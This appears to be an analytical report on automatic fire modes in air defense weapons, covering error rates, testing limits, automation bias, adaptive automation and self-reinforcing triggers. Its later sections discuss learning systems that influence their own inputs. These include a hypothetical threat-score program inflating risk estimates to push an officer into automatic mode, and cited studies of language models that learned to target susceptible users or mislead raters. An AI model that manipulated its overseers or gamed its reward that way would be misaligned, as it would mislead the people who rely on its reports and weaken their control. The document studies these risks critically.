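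The Navy's engineers gave better guidance on how sensitive a trigger should be. Thomas and colleagues write that automatic self-defense requires the average time between false engagements to be "many, many years". Prengaman and colleagues add that the acceptable error rate should depend on the harm an error would cause, so a system may point a radar at a doubtful track far more readily than it launches a missile.

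The system tries to meet this requirement with the running score for track quality described earlier. Suppose that a radar produces one false track a day, and that each further echo has a one in a hundred chance of being unrelated clutter. Requiring one more echo then multiplies the expected time between false tracks by about a hundred, and requiring two raises it from one day to 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The system can get from an unusable error rate to a respectable one in a few sweeps, provided that the errors are independent.

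If one ship running the system continuously in automatic mode would have a false engagement about every 27 years, a fleet of 100 such ships could expect one about every 100 days. Ships use the mode far less than that, but the fleet-wide rate is a good reason to limit the hours when it is on.

The calculation also covers only false tracks. Prengaman and colleagues treat firing at a real but friendly aircraft as a separate and "very serious" problem that requires automatic identification. The average time between such errors depends on how many friendly aircraft come near and how well IFF works, and a track score cannot compensate for a broken transponder.

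### What tests can prove

A buyer who asks for a very low error rate then has to find out whether the system achieves it. Suppose that the true chance of a false engagement is p per trial. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, testers need that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ about 3 ÷ p

Showing that the error rate is probably below the limit of 2.4 per million sorties would take about 1.2 million trials without a false engagement. One failure would raise the requirement to about 1.9 million. A hundred flights past a battery without a false engagement would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. Even if the batteries had shot down nobody in 2003, the 41,000 sorties would have shown only that the rate was probably below 73 per million, still 30 times the limit.

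Requirements stated in years have the same problem. Showing that a system averages at least ten years between false engagements takes about 30 years of operation without one. Thirty ships could do it in a year if their crews recorded every case in which the system would have fired.

Real tests are much smaller. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, from the Pentagon operational testing office's fiscal year 2020 report, describes follow-on tests of an airborne version of the shared-tracking network. Testing time was limited, and the office considered the tests inadequate to determine whether the system was effective.

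Simulation can supply the missing trials cheaply, but a million runs help only if they include the conditions that cause real errors. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing hadn't revealed how it would affect the software. Scharre also cites error rates of 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing. At those rates, a million-line program would contain 100 to 500 errors, though most would probably never cause a weapon to fire. A software update can add new errors, so it also weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

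Testers can try to avoid running millions of trials by measuring each safeguard separately. If classification wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000, and IFF fails to clear one in 1,000, a few thousand trials of each could support those figures. Multiplying them gives one error in a million. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and on the Patriot that shot down the Tornado, one safeguard, the crew, relied on another, the computer's classification. If testers can't assume independence, they have to measure how often the safeguards fail together, which takes millions of trials for an event that rare.

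## Can people take control back in time?

In automatic mode, the last safeguard against a false engagement is a person who can stop the weapon. That person can act while the system prepares to fire and, with weapons such as Patriot, while its interceptor is in the air. The table shows how long the person has to intervene, assuming, as in the first section, that the system takes 10 seconds to react and its interceptor averages 700 meters per second.

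| Approaching object | Before launch | Interceptor in flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, first seen at 24.7 km | 10 s | 22 s | 32 s |
| 700 m/s, first seen at 24.7 km | 10 s | 13 s | 23 s |
| 926 m/s, first seen at 18.5 km | 10 s | 6 s | 16 s |

A manual decision typically takes about 15 seconds. An operator who starts thinking at the first detection could therefore have just enough time to stop a mistake in all three cases, but one who starts only when the missile leaves the launcher would have enough time only for the slowest object.

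Friendly jets coming home usually fly no faster than that slowest object, so there would normally be enough time for a veto. But the operator also has to be paying attention, know enough to doubt the computer, and be willing to overrule it.

### Boredom, panic and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defense center, asked how to make crews alert at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory took up the question, thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant through long, uneventful periods. Automation gives them less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch.

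Monitoring also weakens situation awareness, which is knowing what is nearby, what it means and what will probably happen next. Operators who run each engagement themselves build this awareness as they work, but those who only monitor have to rebuild it when something goes wrong. Hawley cites considerable evidence that they notice trouble later and take longer to resume control. Vane's "one minute of panic" referred to Patriot crews scrambling to do this. Operators' manual skills also fade with disuse, and instructors find it hard to simulate the extreme situations that call for those skills.

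People also come to trust a system that works well for a long time, and they stop checking it. Vane complained of "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley found that Patriot units trained for air battles much as they trained to set up equipment, by mastering a routine. Crews who were good at the routine believed they were ready for combat.

Hawley concludes from this that a poorly trained crew in effect makes an automated system fully automatic. Operators who accept every classification will let every shot through, whatever mode the system is in. Hawley no longer knows what adequate training for this job would be, and suspects that no one can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon. That may go too far, since the Gettysburg crew did hold fire on a third jet, although only after shooting at two others.

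Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of weapons. They cataloged the automated features of 28 air defense systems and studied four systems that had shot down aircraft by mistake. Besides the Vincennes and Patriot cases, they covered the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. They argue that militaries have handed tasks to machines one at a time, leaving operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, then only seconds to work out whether a complicated machine has made an error.

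Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, besides the ability to abort. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinize the system's choice instead of over-trusting it. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. The Army had not taught them about the classification fault, they had no wider air picture, and they had been trained to trust the system.

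The four cases are less convincing as evidence of how often supervision fails, because Bode and Watts chose cases in which it had failed. When an operator stops a bad engagement, there is no wreckage and usually no public report. The Vincennes also fits their argument poorly, since its crew had active control and misread correct data. Their claim that better training is necessary but won't be enough is more convincing.

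### When intervening is the danger

Hawley still supports automatic operation against a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive at once than people can handle one by one. Operators who distrust the system and keep interrupting it could let missiles through.

Some simple algebra shows when this risk outweighs the benefit of a veto. Suppose that a fraction q of the objects that set off the trigger are hostile. The crew stops a fraction v of the false engagements, but also mistakenly stops a fraction w of the correct ones. The average benefit of the veto per engagement is

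(1 − q) × v × (cost of a false engagement) − q × w × (cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the veto does more good than harm only when

v ÷ w > q ÷ (1 − q)

In Iraq in 2003, nine of Patriot's 11 targets were hostile, so the right side is 4.5. A crew that could stop half the false engagements would have broken even while wrongly stopping one correct engagement in nine. In a barrage where 99 of every 100 targets are hostile, the same crew would break even only if it wrongly stopped about one correct engagement in 200. Few people under attack are likely to be that accurate, so a crew whose veto helps on an ordinary day could do more harm than good in a barrage.

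The formula also covers Hawley's poorly trained crew. If they never intervene, v and w are both zero, and the veto is worth nothing.

This is a good argument for letting the machine fire during the barrage, but it doesn't justify leaving automatic mode on afterward. As the attack ends and friendly aircraft return, a smaller share of the tracks is hostile, and the veto becomes valuable again. A commander could also drop the veto only for tracks too fast to be friendly aircraft, but that would still require the radar to measure speed correctly.

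### What experiments show about overruling a machine

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on a machine. It can lead a person to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that it can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes.

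*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a task resembling air defense. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, took part. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds of the task. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

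People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right switched about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. These figures measure reliance, not error, because some of the people who switched were accepting good advice.

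In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The best measure of automation bias comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the comparison group 18.2% (15.0–21.3%). These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI.

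The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the young people from the public hardly distinguished between the two.

That is encouraging, but military training may not have caused the difference, because West Point selects its students and the public answered three years before they did. Background in AI, which affected results in the larger survey, had no clear effect in this one.

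Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, in about 45% of the rounds counted. This figure is probably too high. They write that they counted only rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. The analysis therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. In those rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer would have counted as rejecting correct advice.

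In both experiments, participants who did nothing kept their own answer, so laziness or hesitation protected them from bad advice. But in automatic mode, an operator who does nothing lets the weapon fire. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not test errors of omission, which matter most for a veto. The low rate among cadets is therefore better evidence for semi-automatic mode than for automatic mode.

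More reliable machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable weapon can still be safer, even if its crew catches a smaller share of its errors. If a system makes ten errors and its crew catches half, five get through. If an improved system makes one error and the crew has a one-in-four chance of catching it, an average of 0.75 errors get through. But a buyer can't assume that the crew will catch errors as well after the upgrade as before.

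Leaving people a real task can help keep them attentive. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets while pilots decided whether to release the weapon. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation, and the researchers recommended leaving weapon release to the pilot. However, this is semi-automatic mode, which a defender may not have time to use.

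### Letting the machine take over only when necessary

If people monitor badly when bored and decide badly when overloaded, designers could vary how much the machine does. This approach is called adaptive automation. Research on it is the main source of work on the rarer design from the first section, in which crossing a threshold switches the mode.

In an early proposal from the 1980s, Barnes and Grossman suggested that a critical event, such as a sudden attack, could start an aircraft's defensive measures without waiting for the pilot. If no such event occurred, the pilot would stay in control. In 1988, W. B. Rouse stated the general idea that a machine should help only when human performance needs support.

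Parasuraman and colleagues later sorted the possible triggers into groups. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe five:

- **Critical events**, such as a missile crossing a set distance.
- **Operator performance**, such as slower responses.
- **Physiology**, such as heart rate or brain activity.
- **A model of the operator's workload**, based for instance on how many tracks are on the screen.
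- **A hybrid** of several of these.

Each type of trigger has weaknesses. A critical event may cause a takeover from an operator who is coping well. Physiological signs lag behind the workload, and an operator with a racing heart may be working hard and doing the job well. Operators could also ask for help, but an overloaded person may not do so.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, studied whether the machine should have final authority. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), he argued that the division of work between person and machine must change with the situation. One of his models concerned takeoff, when a crew may have only seconds to decide whether to stop before running out of runway. His models used probabilities to determine whether the person or the machine should have authority in such an emergency.

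A simplified calculation shows the logic. Suppose that people always decide correctly if they have time, but that with probability L they are too late, and that nothing happens without their approval. As before, q is the chance that the threat is real. If the machine acts on every alarm without a veto, it does better than the person when

q × L × (cost of a miss) > (1 − q) × (cost of a false action)

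If firing on a false alarm is as bad as missing a real attack, and 90% of alarms are real, the machine should have authority once the person would be late more than about 11% of the time. If only half the alarms are real, it never should. The answer can change during a single attack, since a person is more likely to be late as the missile gets closer. People also make mistakes when they have enough time, which somewhat strengthens the case for giving the machine authority.

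### The Dutch naval experiments

De Greef and Arciszewski, who worked at the Dutch research organization TNO, developed triggers for a warship's operations room. Their system stores the operator's and the computer's separate assessments of every track. At the lowest level of automation the computer gives advice when asked, and at the next it points out disagreements. At the "veto" level it acts and alerts the operator, who can intervene, and at the highest level it acts without an alert.

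They separated two reasons for a takeover. If the operator is overloaded, the computer takes over some of the work, preferably tasks the operator can give up without losing track of events. This requires measuring the operator's workload, which turned out to be difficult. If the operator has merely missed something urgent, the computer deals only with that object. Distance triggers this kind of takeover, for example when a hostile missile has come within a set range and nobody has engaged it.

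In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski (2007) tried using response times, based on recordings of a Dutch warfare officer responding to the computer's signals. They set a threshold of 35.9 seconds, which was the officer's average of 32.9 seconds plus a margin of 3. In one scenario, seven of 21 responses were slower than that. They concluded that the measure would work only occasionally and needed other information.

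The trigger's margin was the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average rather than how much individual responses vary. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so the trigger will eventually be set off by responses barely slower than average. The trigger would also be far too slow for missile defense, because a missile flying at 700 meters per second hits about 35 seconds after it appears, before a response could count as late.

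De Greef and Arciszewski tested whether the number and type of tracks could predict workload. Eighteen university students each ran three simulated scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way. Every 100 seconds they rated their workload from one to five. Among the 17 students with usable data, ratings rose with the number of tracks, and the effect was very large (F(2,32) = 190.6, p < 0.001). The scenarios with more tracks also had more hostile ones, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

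In the experiment with professionals, four Dutch warfare officers and four assistants ran 20-minute scenarios involving either conventional warfare or smuggling. The smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks, and participants responded more slowly and left more signals unanswered. Yet they didn't rate their workload significantly higher (p = 0.31). They seem to have kept it manageable by focusing on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk elsewhere. One admitted that he should have given the top workload rating much of the time because he wasn't getting all the work done.

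A system that relied on the crew's own ratings would therefore have given them no extra help when they were falling behind. De Greef and Arciszewski recommend including at least some measure of performance. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only eight participants, but the finding matters to any commander who asks a crew whether they are coping.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports that, in an evaluation with eight naval officers, the adaptive version with a hybrid trigger improved efficiency by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated scenarios. The researchers found no negative side effects, but a side effect that affects nearly one officer in three would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing in a group of eight.

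In the related comparison that de Greef and Arciszewski describe, the triggers relied mainly on performance and less on the workload model. This is the best evidence that adaptive automation can help naval officers, but it doesn't show which trigger works best, because the experiments only compared having adaptive automation with not having it. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues also call the best method unclear and propose combining critical events with the operator's state. Gains in handling and identifying tracks also don't show that a machine would make better decisions about whether to fire.

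### Giving authority back

Researchers have studied when a machine should take over much more than how it should give control back. There are three main ways to return control to people, and there is little direct evidence for any of them.

A **time limit** ends automatic mode after a set period. It reduces false engagements mostly by reducing the hours spent in that mode. The example system in the previous section would average one false engagement about every 27 years in continuous use, but one every 324 years if its crew used it for two hours a day. This assumes that errors are spread evenly over time, which is doubtful because crews are most likely to use automatic mode around an attack, when errors may be more common. The Gettysburg shootdown happened when jets were returning on a night of real missile attacks. A fixed limit could also expire in the middle of an attack. Some laboratory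 experiments have used periods of automation as short as ten seconds, but they studied who should start the automation, not whether people can safely take back control.

**Automatic reversion** returns control when the condition that caused the takeover ends. De Greef and Arciszewski favor this because too little work can damage attention as badly as too much. The risk is that control will bounce back and forth. For example, the computer takes some tracks, the operator catches up, the computer returns the tracks, and the operator falls behind again. Veltman and Jansen, in *The Role of Operator State Assessment in Adaptive Automation* (2006), warn that operators already adjust to the demands of a task, so a system that also adjusts is likely to be unstable.

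Engineers can reduce rapid switching by setting a lower threshold for returning control to humans. A ship might switch to automatic mode at ten inbound objects and return to human approval only after the number has stayed below five for two minutes. The operator would still need time to rebuild a picture of the situation. The Dutch results offer some support for adaptive systems as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of handing control back.

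Under a **required renewal**, automatic mode ends unless a person confirms it again. Trains use a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver stops responding. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a ship whose automatic mode lapses may be defenseless against the next missile. No trial of renewal on an air defense weapon seems to have been published, so the case for it rests on analogy and on research about vigilance.

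This suggests keeping renewals infrequent. If a crew had to confirm every 30 minutes and forgot once in 100 times, the mode would lapse by accident about every two days. The crew would also probably start pressing the button without thinking. Even then, if circumstances changed at a random moment, the next confirmation would be 15 minutes away on average. It may work better to require renewal when something relevant happens, such as a carrier starting to bring its aircraft home.

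## Can a defense system create the conditions that fire its own trigger?

People can take control back only if the trigger's reading falls once the threat has gone. The reading may not fall if the defense itself is adding to it.

A force can set off its own defense system by accident when its equipment gives off signals or launches objects that its sensors mistake for a threat. This has happened in war. An enemy who works out what the sensors respond to can also set off the system on purpose, and deceiving an enemy's sensors is an old practice. A system that learns from experience could come to influence its own readings, or the people who act on them, because doing so improves its score. Learned influence of this kind has appeared in computer experiments.

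### Phantom Scuds

The clearest accident happened in Patriot's first war. The coalition began bombing Iraq on January 17, 1991, and the next day Patriots near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, reacted to ballistic missiles that did not exist. The first real missile attack on the area came on the evening of January 20.

According to a postwar account by the Department of Defense, the back of the Patriot's radar was open to stray signals, and software flaws let the computer process those signals as targets. The signals came from radar aircraft, airport radars, test equipment, communications systems and the jamming pods that fighters carry to confuse enemy radars.

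The Department counted 20 false targets. Patriots fired at only some of them, but they launched 22 missiles at false targets according to one report, and 24 according to an official. In this early period, computers directed the batteries' responses, and the soldiers had no part in deciding whether to fire.

The repairs included makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars and new software to address the processing flaws. The batteries also switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. The Department found no evidence that Patriots engaged a false target after January 23, and it presumes that the equipment and software fixes were responsible. But it doesn't date the switch to manual firing, so it's hard to tell how much each measure helped.

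Twenty false targets in six days is far from the "many, many years" between false engagements that the Navy's engineers wanted. Strictly speaking, though, other equipment set off Patriot's trigger, and most of that equipment was on the same side. A test of one battery on a quiet range might have missed the fault, which appeared only when an air force was operating around the radar. Radar interference probably also produced the false track in the 2003 F/A-18 case.

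The false alarms also produced apparent evidence of an attack. On January 18 an Army unit reported three powerful explosions over Dhahran's air base. One Army document recorded that Patriots had intercepted one missile and that another had hit Khobar, where American troops were living. A battery got credit for the first successful Scud interception. Troops went to the highest level of chemical protection, and a reconnaissance vehicle searched for chemical agent but found none. According to one chronology, the explosions came from a friendly aircraft dropping bombs in a disposal area. The Department found only one record from the time that correctly described the missile reports as wrong.

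The account does not show that these reports led to more launches. But an officer who read them while deciding whether to leave a battery in automatic mode would have concluded that automatic mode had just saved an air base.

Hawley describes this war differently, writing that apart from the reported near misses, "nothing out of the ordinary actually occurred." He may have meant only that Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, which the Department doesn't dispute. If he meant more than that, the remark is hard to reconcile with the more than 20 missiles fired at nothing. The Department also describes units giving up automatic fire, whereas Hawley describes an Army that came home trusting it more. Both could be true if the Army thought the shrouds and software had solved the problem. The Department is the better source on the launches because it worked from operational reports and an Army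 official's admission in 1992, while Hawley was writing 26 years later and mainly about the danger to aircraft.

### A battleship's decoys

On February 25, 1991, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi-occupied Faylakah Island. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, a British warship shot down an Iraqi anti-ship missile, and during the engagement Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles. Jarrett's Phalanx fired a quick burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. All but one bounced off, and the other went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

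TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst in a second alert later that afternoon. In this version there was no missile. Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well, and the British destroyer HMS Exeter saw the smoke and warned that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it. If TWZ is right, the gun fired at decoys that had been launched in response to smoke.

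The Department says the gun malfunctioned "for some reason." That's plausible, since chaff drifts with the wind and should fail a speed test meant for missiles. But in both accounts, the gun was in automatic mode and fired at chaff that a friendly ship, Missouri, had launched moments earlier. The gun relied only on motion and radar return, which could not show who had launched the chaff.

### When an enemy supplies the signal

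In TWZ's version, Iraqi troops blew up an oil well and, apparently by accident, caused an American gun to fire toward an American battleship. An enemy who understood the trigger could try this deliberately. Decoys can imitate a missile's radar return or flight path, and false signals can create tracks of objects that don't exist. The defense may then waste interceptors or fire at a bystander. After several false alarms, its crew may also lose confidence in the system and turn automatic mode off before the real attack.

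Waste is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a ship carries 60 interceptors and fires two at every track that meets its criteria, so it can engage 30 tracks. If four of every five tracks are decoys, the ship runs out of interceptors after engaging six real missiles.

No single shot in that sequence has to be a mistake. The formula for setting a threshold, given earlier, left out the price of an interceptor. For a choice between "decoy" and "missile," with no friendly aircraft nearby, the price is what matters, and firing is worthwhile when

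(chance that the track is real) × (cost of a hit on the ship) > cost of the interceptors

If a hit costs 100 times as much as the interceptors fired at each track, the ship should fire even when 98 tracks in 100 are decoys. Firing can therefore be the right decision every time and still empty the magazine. Each remaining interceptor becomes more valuable as the supply shrinks, so the criteria for firing should tighten during the attack. Under a fixed rule, they won't tighten unless someone wrote that into the rule.

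An enemy can also make a real missile look harmless. Both kinds of deception undermine the error rates that engineers measured in tests, because those rates hold only if objects in the sky don't change to suit the criteria. Statisticians call a civilian version of this strategic classification. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes it as people changing their own features before being classified, and treats it as a special case of a more general problem.

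### Predictions that change what they predict

The general problem is that a prediction can influence the predicted outcome, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative prediction. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Engineers normally look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. When predictions are performative, the data depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a case Z, and D(θ) for the mix of cases that arises once people act on that model. The quantity to minimize is then

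PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice, so a model can reduce its error either by predicting better or by changing the cases.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the model's forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a neutral forecast of 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecast of 70% then raises the chance of heads to 74%. Retraining on the new results gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and with further retraining the process settles at 75%. They call the model stable at that point because retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

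The stable forecast is accurate, but it doesn't have the lowest average squared error. Under the formula, the forecast with the lowest error is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and the second effect is larger. The same could happen with a threat score if people act on it, so rewarding a small average error would not guarantee an accurate score.

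The mix of cases can also change because some people leave. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which high interest rates drive away safer borrowers. Up to four fifths of the pool can then come from a higher-risk group, and the lender trains its next model on that pool. Something similar might happen in air defense. If airlines avoid an area because a battery there is quick to fire, military aircraft make up more of the remaining traffic. Software retrained on that traffic would treat unknown tracks as more dangerous, even though the number of attackers had not increased.

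*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods developed since 2020. Repeated retraining can usually find a stable model quickly if the world reacts smoothly. Finding the model with the lowest error is usually much harder, because it requires knowing how the world would react to every alternative. A navigation company could learn some of this by trying different versions on real drivers, but an air defense command can't try several firing thresholds on real airliners.

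### A learner that was supposed to ignore the future

No part of the coin example has the goal of moving the coin. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a learning system would come to use this kind of influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They don't consider such a change bad in itself. A collision alarm that works prevents the crashes it predicts, just as a good air defense removes the missiles it detects. The shift becomes a problem when a system improves its score by causing a change that its designers didn't want.

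Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that a learner discovers and acts on. An incentive is present if influencing the inputs would raise the learner's score. Many learning methods never find such an incentive, often because they consider only immediate results. The researchers wanted to know how reliably this keeps learners from trying to influence their inputs.

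In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward in each round depends on its choices in that round and the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round worth a full point more. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should always defect. If it keeps cooperating, it is giving up reward now to improve its later circumstances, which is the behavior the setting was supposed to prevent.

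The test was run five times with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In two runs the learner came to defect, as intended. In the other three it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It mostly repeated its previous choice, so most of its experience was of cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, or defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. As a result, it estimated cooperation to be about as good as defection, without having planned ahead.

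Five runs of a toy game can't establish how often this would happen elsewhere, but they show that setting a learner to ignore the future may not work. Adding an outer layer of training, which copied the best performers and discarded the worst, could also bring out the unwanted behavior in simple learners that had passed the test without it. In a simulated news recommender, that extra layer raised accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in the users' interests and the mix of users. When equally accurate systems were compared, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, so a weak prototype could pass a test that a better version would fail.

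### Threat scores and the officer who enables the mode

An air defense system can influence its own trigger without altering the radar picture, because the officer who has to enable automatic mode may be relying on a threat score from the system's software.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to check such a design before anyone builds it. The designer draws a diagram of the system's decision, its reward and everything relevant in between, with arrows from causes to effects. The design allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable, meaning a reason to influence it as a means to reward, if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. In a news recommender rewarded for clicks, one path runs from the chosen posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the recommender may earn more reward by changing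 those opinions.

Software that produces a threat score could similarly earn a reward by influencing the officer who reads the score. Suppose the officer enables automatic mode whenever the software puts the chance of an attack at 30% or more, and the developers reward the software for every attack that occurs while the mode is already on. If the software estimates the chance at 20% one night, reporting 20% can't earn the reward, because the mode stays off. Reporting 35% would earn it one time in five, with no penalty for the other four. Deducting points for unnecessary alerts would help, but by choosing the size of the deduction, the developers would be deciding how readily a ship enters automatic mode.

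Designers could instead reward the software for accuracy, but they would need reliable records of what each track turned out to be. In January 1991 an Army record credited a Patriot battery with intercepting a Scud that didn't exist. Software trained on that record would have learned to classify similar stray signals as missiles. The danger is greatest if everything the weapon destroys is logged as hostile, because every threat score that leads to a kill is then recorded as correct.

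A diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't compare the strength of incentives, and that the designer has to know the causes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that an incentive affects behavior only if it enters the agent's actual decision problem.

The recent evidence of learned influence over people comes from language models. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites 2025 work by Williams and colleagues, who found that models trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when the models could see users' traits. The paper reproduced a similar pattern in its own training. It also cites Wen and colleagues, who showed that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead its raters. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports misaligned behavior in language models that competed for simulated audiences, though it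 notes that real people can draw on outside knowledge and might punish fabrications.

A watch officer usually has some outside knowledge too, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little. Officers also differ in how readily they accept advice. If software could identify the officer on watch and learned from whether each officer agreed with it, it might learn to present the same radar picture more alarmingly to an officer who tended to agree. None of these studies tested military officers or threat scores, so this remains conjecture.

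Nobody has publicly reported a fielded weapon that learned to influence its own trigger or the officer who enables it. Public accounts of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx describe criteria that people write, and a stored rule can't learn to exaggerate a threat. Because of military secrecy, the lack of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for a civilian product. Still, a weapon could learn this kind of influence only if its software trained on the results of its own advice, and there is no public evidence that these systems train that way.

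### A trigger that holds itself on

A trigger can get stuck on even if it doesn't learn. Suppose an automatic response switches on when a threat reading reaches 10 and stays on while the reading is at least 10. An attack raises the outside threat to 12, which starts the response. The response then adds 7 to the reading, perhaps because the sensors register decoys, debris or stray signals as new threats, and the reading rises to 19.

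Then the attack ends, and the outside threat falls to 4. The reading is now 4 + 7 = 11, so the response will continue as long as the outside threat stays at 4, even though a threat of 4 could not have started it. If the response had added only 5, the reading would have dropped to 9, and the trigger would have released.

More generally, if the threshold is T and the response adds s to the measured threat, the response starts when the outside threat x reaches T but ends only when x falls below T − s.

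| The response adds | Reading once the outside threat is 4 | Trigger | Outside threat needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Releases | Below 10 |
| 5 | 9 | Releases | Below 5 |
| 7 | 11 | Holds | Below 3 |
| 10 | 14 | Holds | None; it holds even at zero |

When the response adds 7, the trigger can be either on or off at any outside threat from 3 up to 10, depending on what happened earlier. The response can also start without a real attack. If the threat is steady at 4, one false reading of 10 would switch on the response, which would then keep itself going. The 1991 radars had many false readings, but nothing suggests that a Patriot launch produced the next false target, so the loop was incomplete in that case.

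The basic theory of performative prediction can't represent a trigger like this because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it assumes that the world responds to each model with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers have since added versions with memory. But even the basic theory allows a similar failure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for a stable model converge on the one with the highest error. A model can agree perfectly with its own data and still be as wrong as possible, much as the stuck trigger correctly registers a reading of 11.

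Sometimes the response lowers the reading, as it should when interceptors destroy missiles. The response can then shut itself off while the outside threat remains. If that threat is 12 and the response subtracts 5, the reading falls to 7, the response stops, the reading climbs back to 12, and the cycle repeats.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to keep the system's own effects out of the reading. The shrouds of 1991 did this physically. Software can do it by subtracting those effects. Subtracting the system's contribution of 7 from the reading of 11 leaves 4, so the trigger releases.

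But subtracting too much is dangerous. If the software subtracts 7 when the response is adding only 5, an outside threat of 11 produces a corrected reading of 11 + 5 − 7 = 9, and the trigger would release in the middle of an attack. Engineers can estimate their own ship's effects fairly well by testing. The effects of a neighbor's decoys or jammers are harder to estimate, and those of an opposing automated force that reacts to the response are harder still. Jarrett's gun would have needed information, within seconds, that Missouri had launched chaff.

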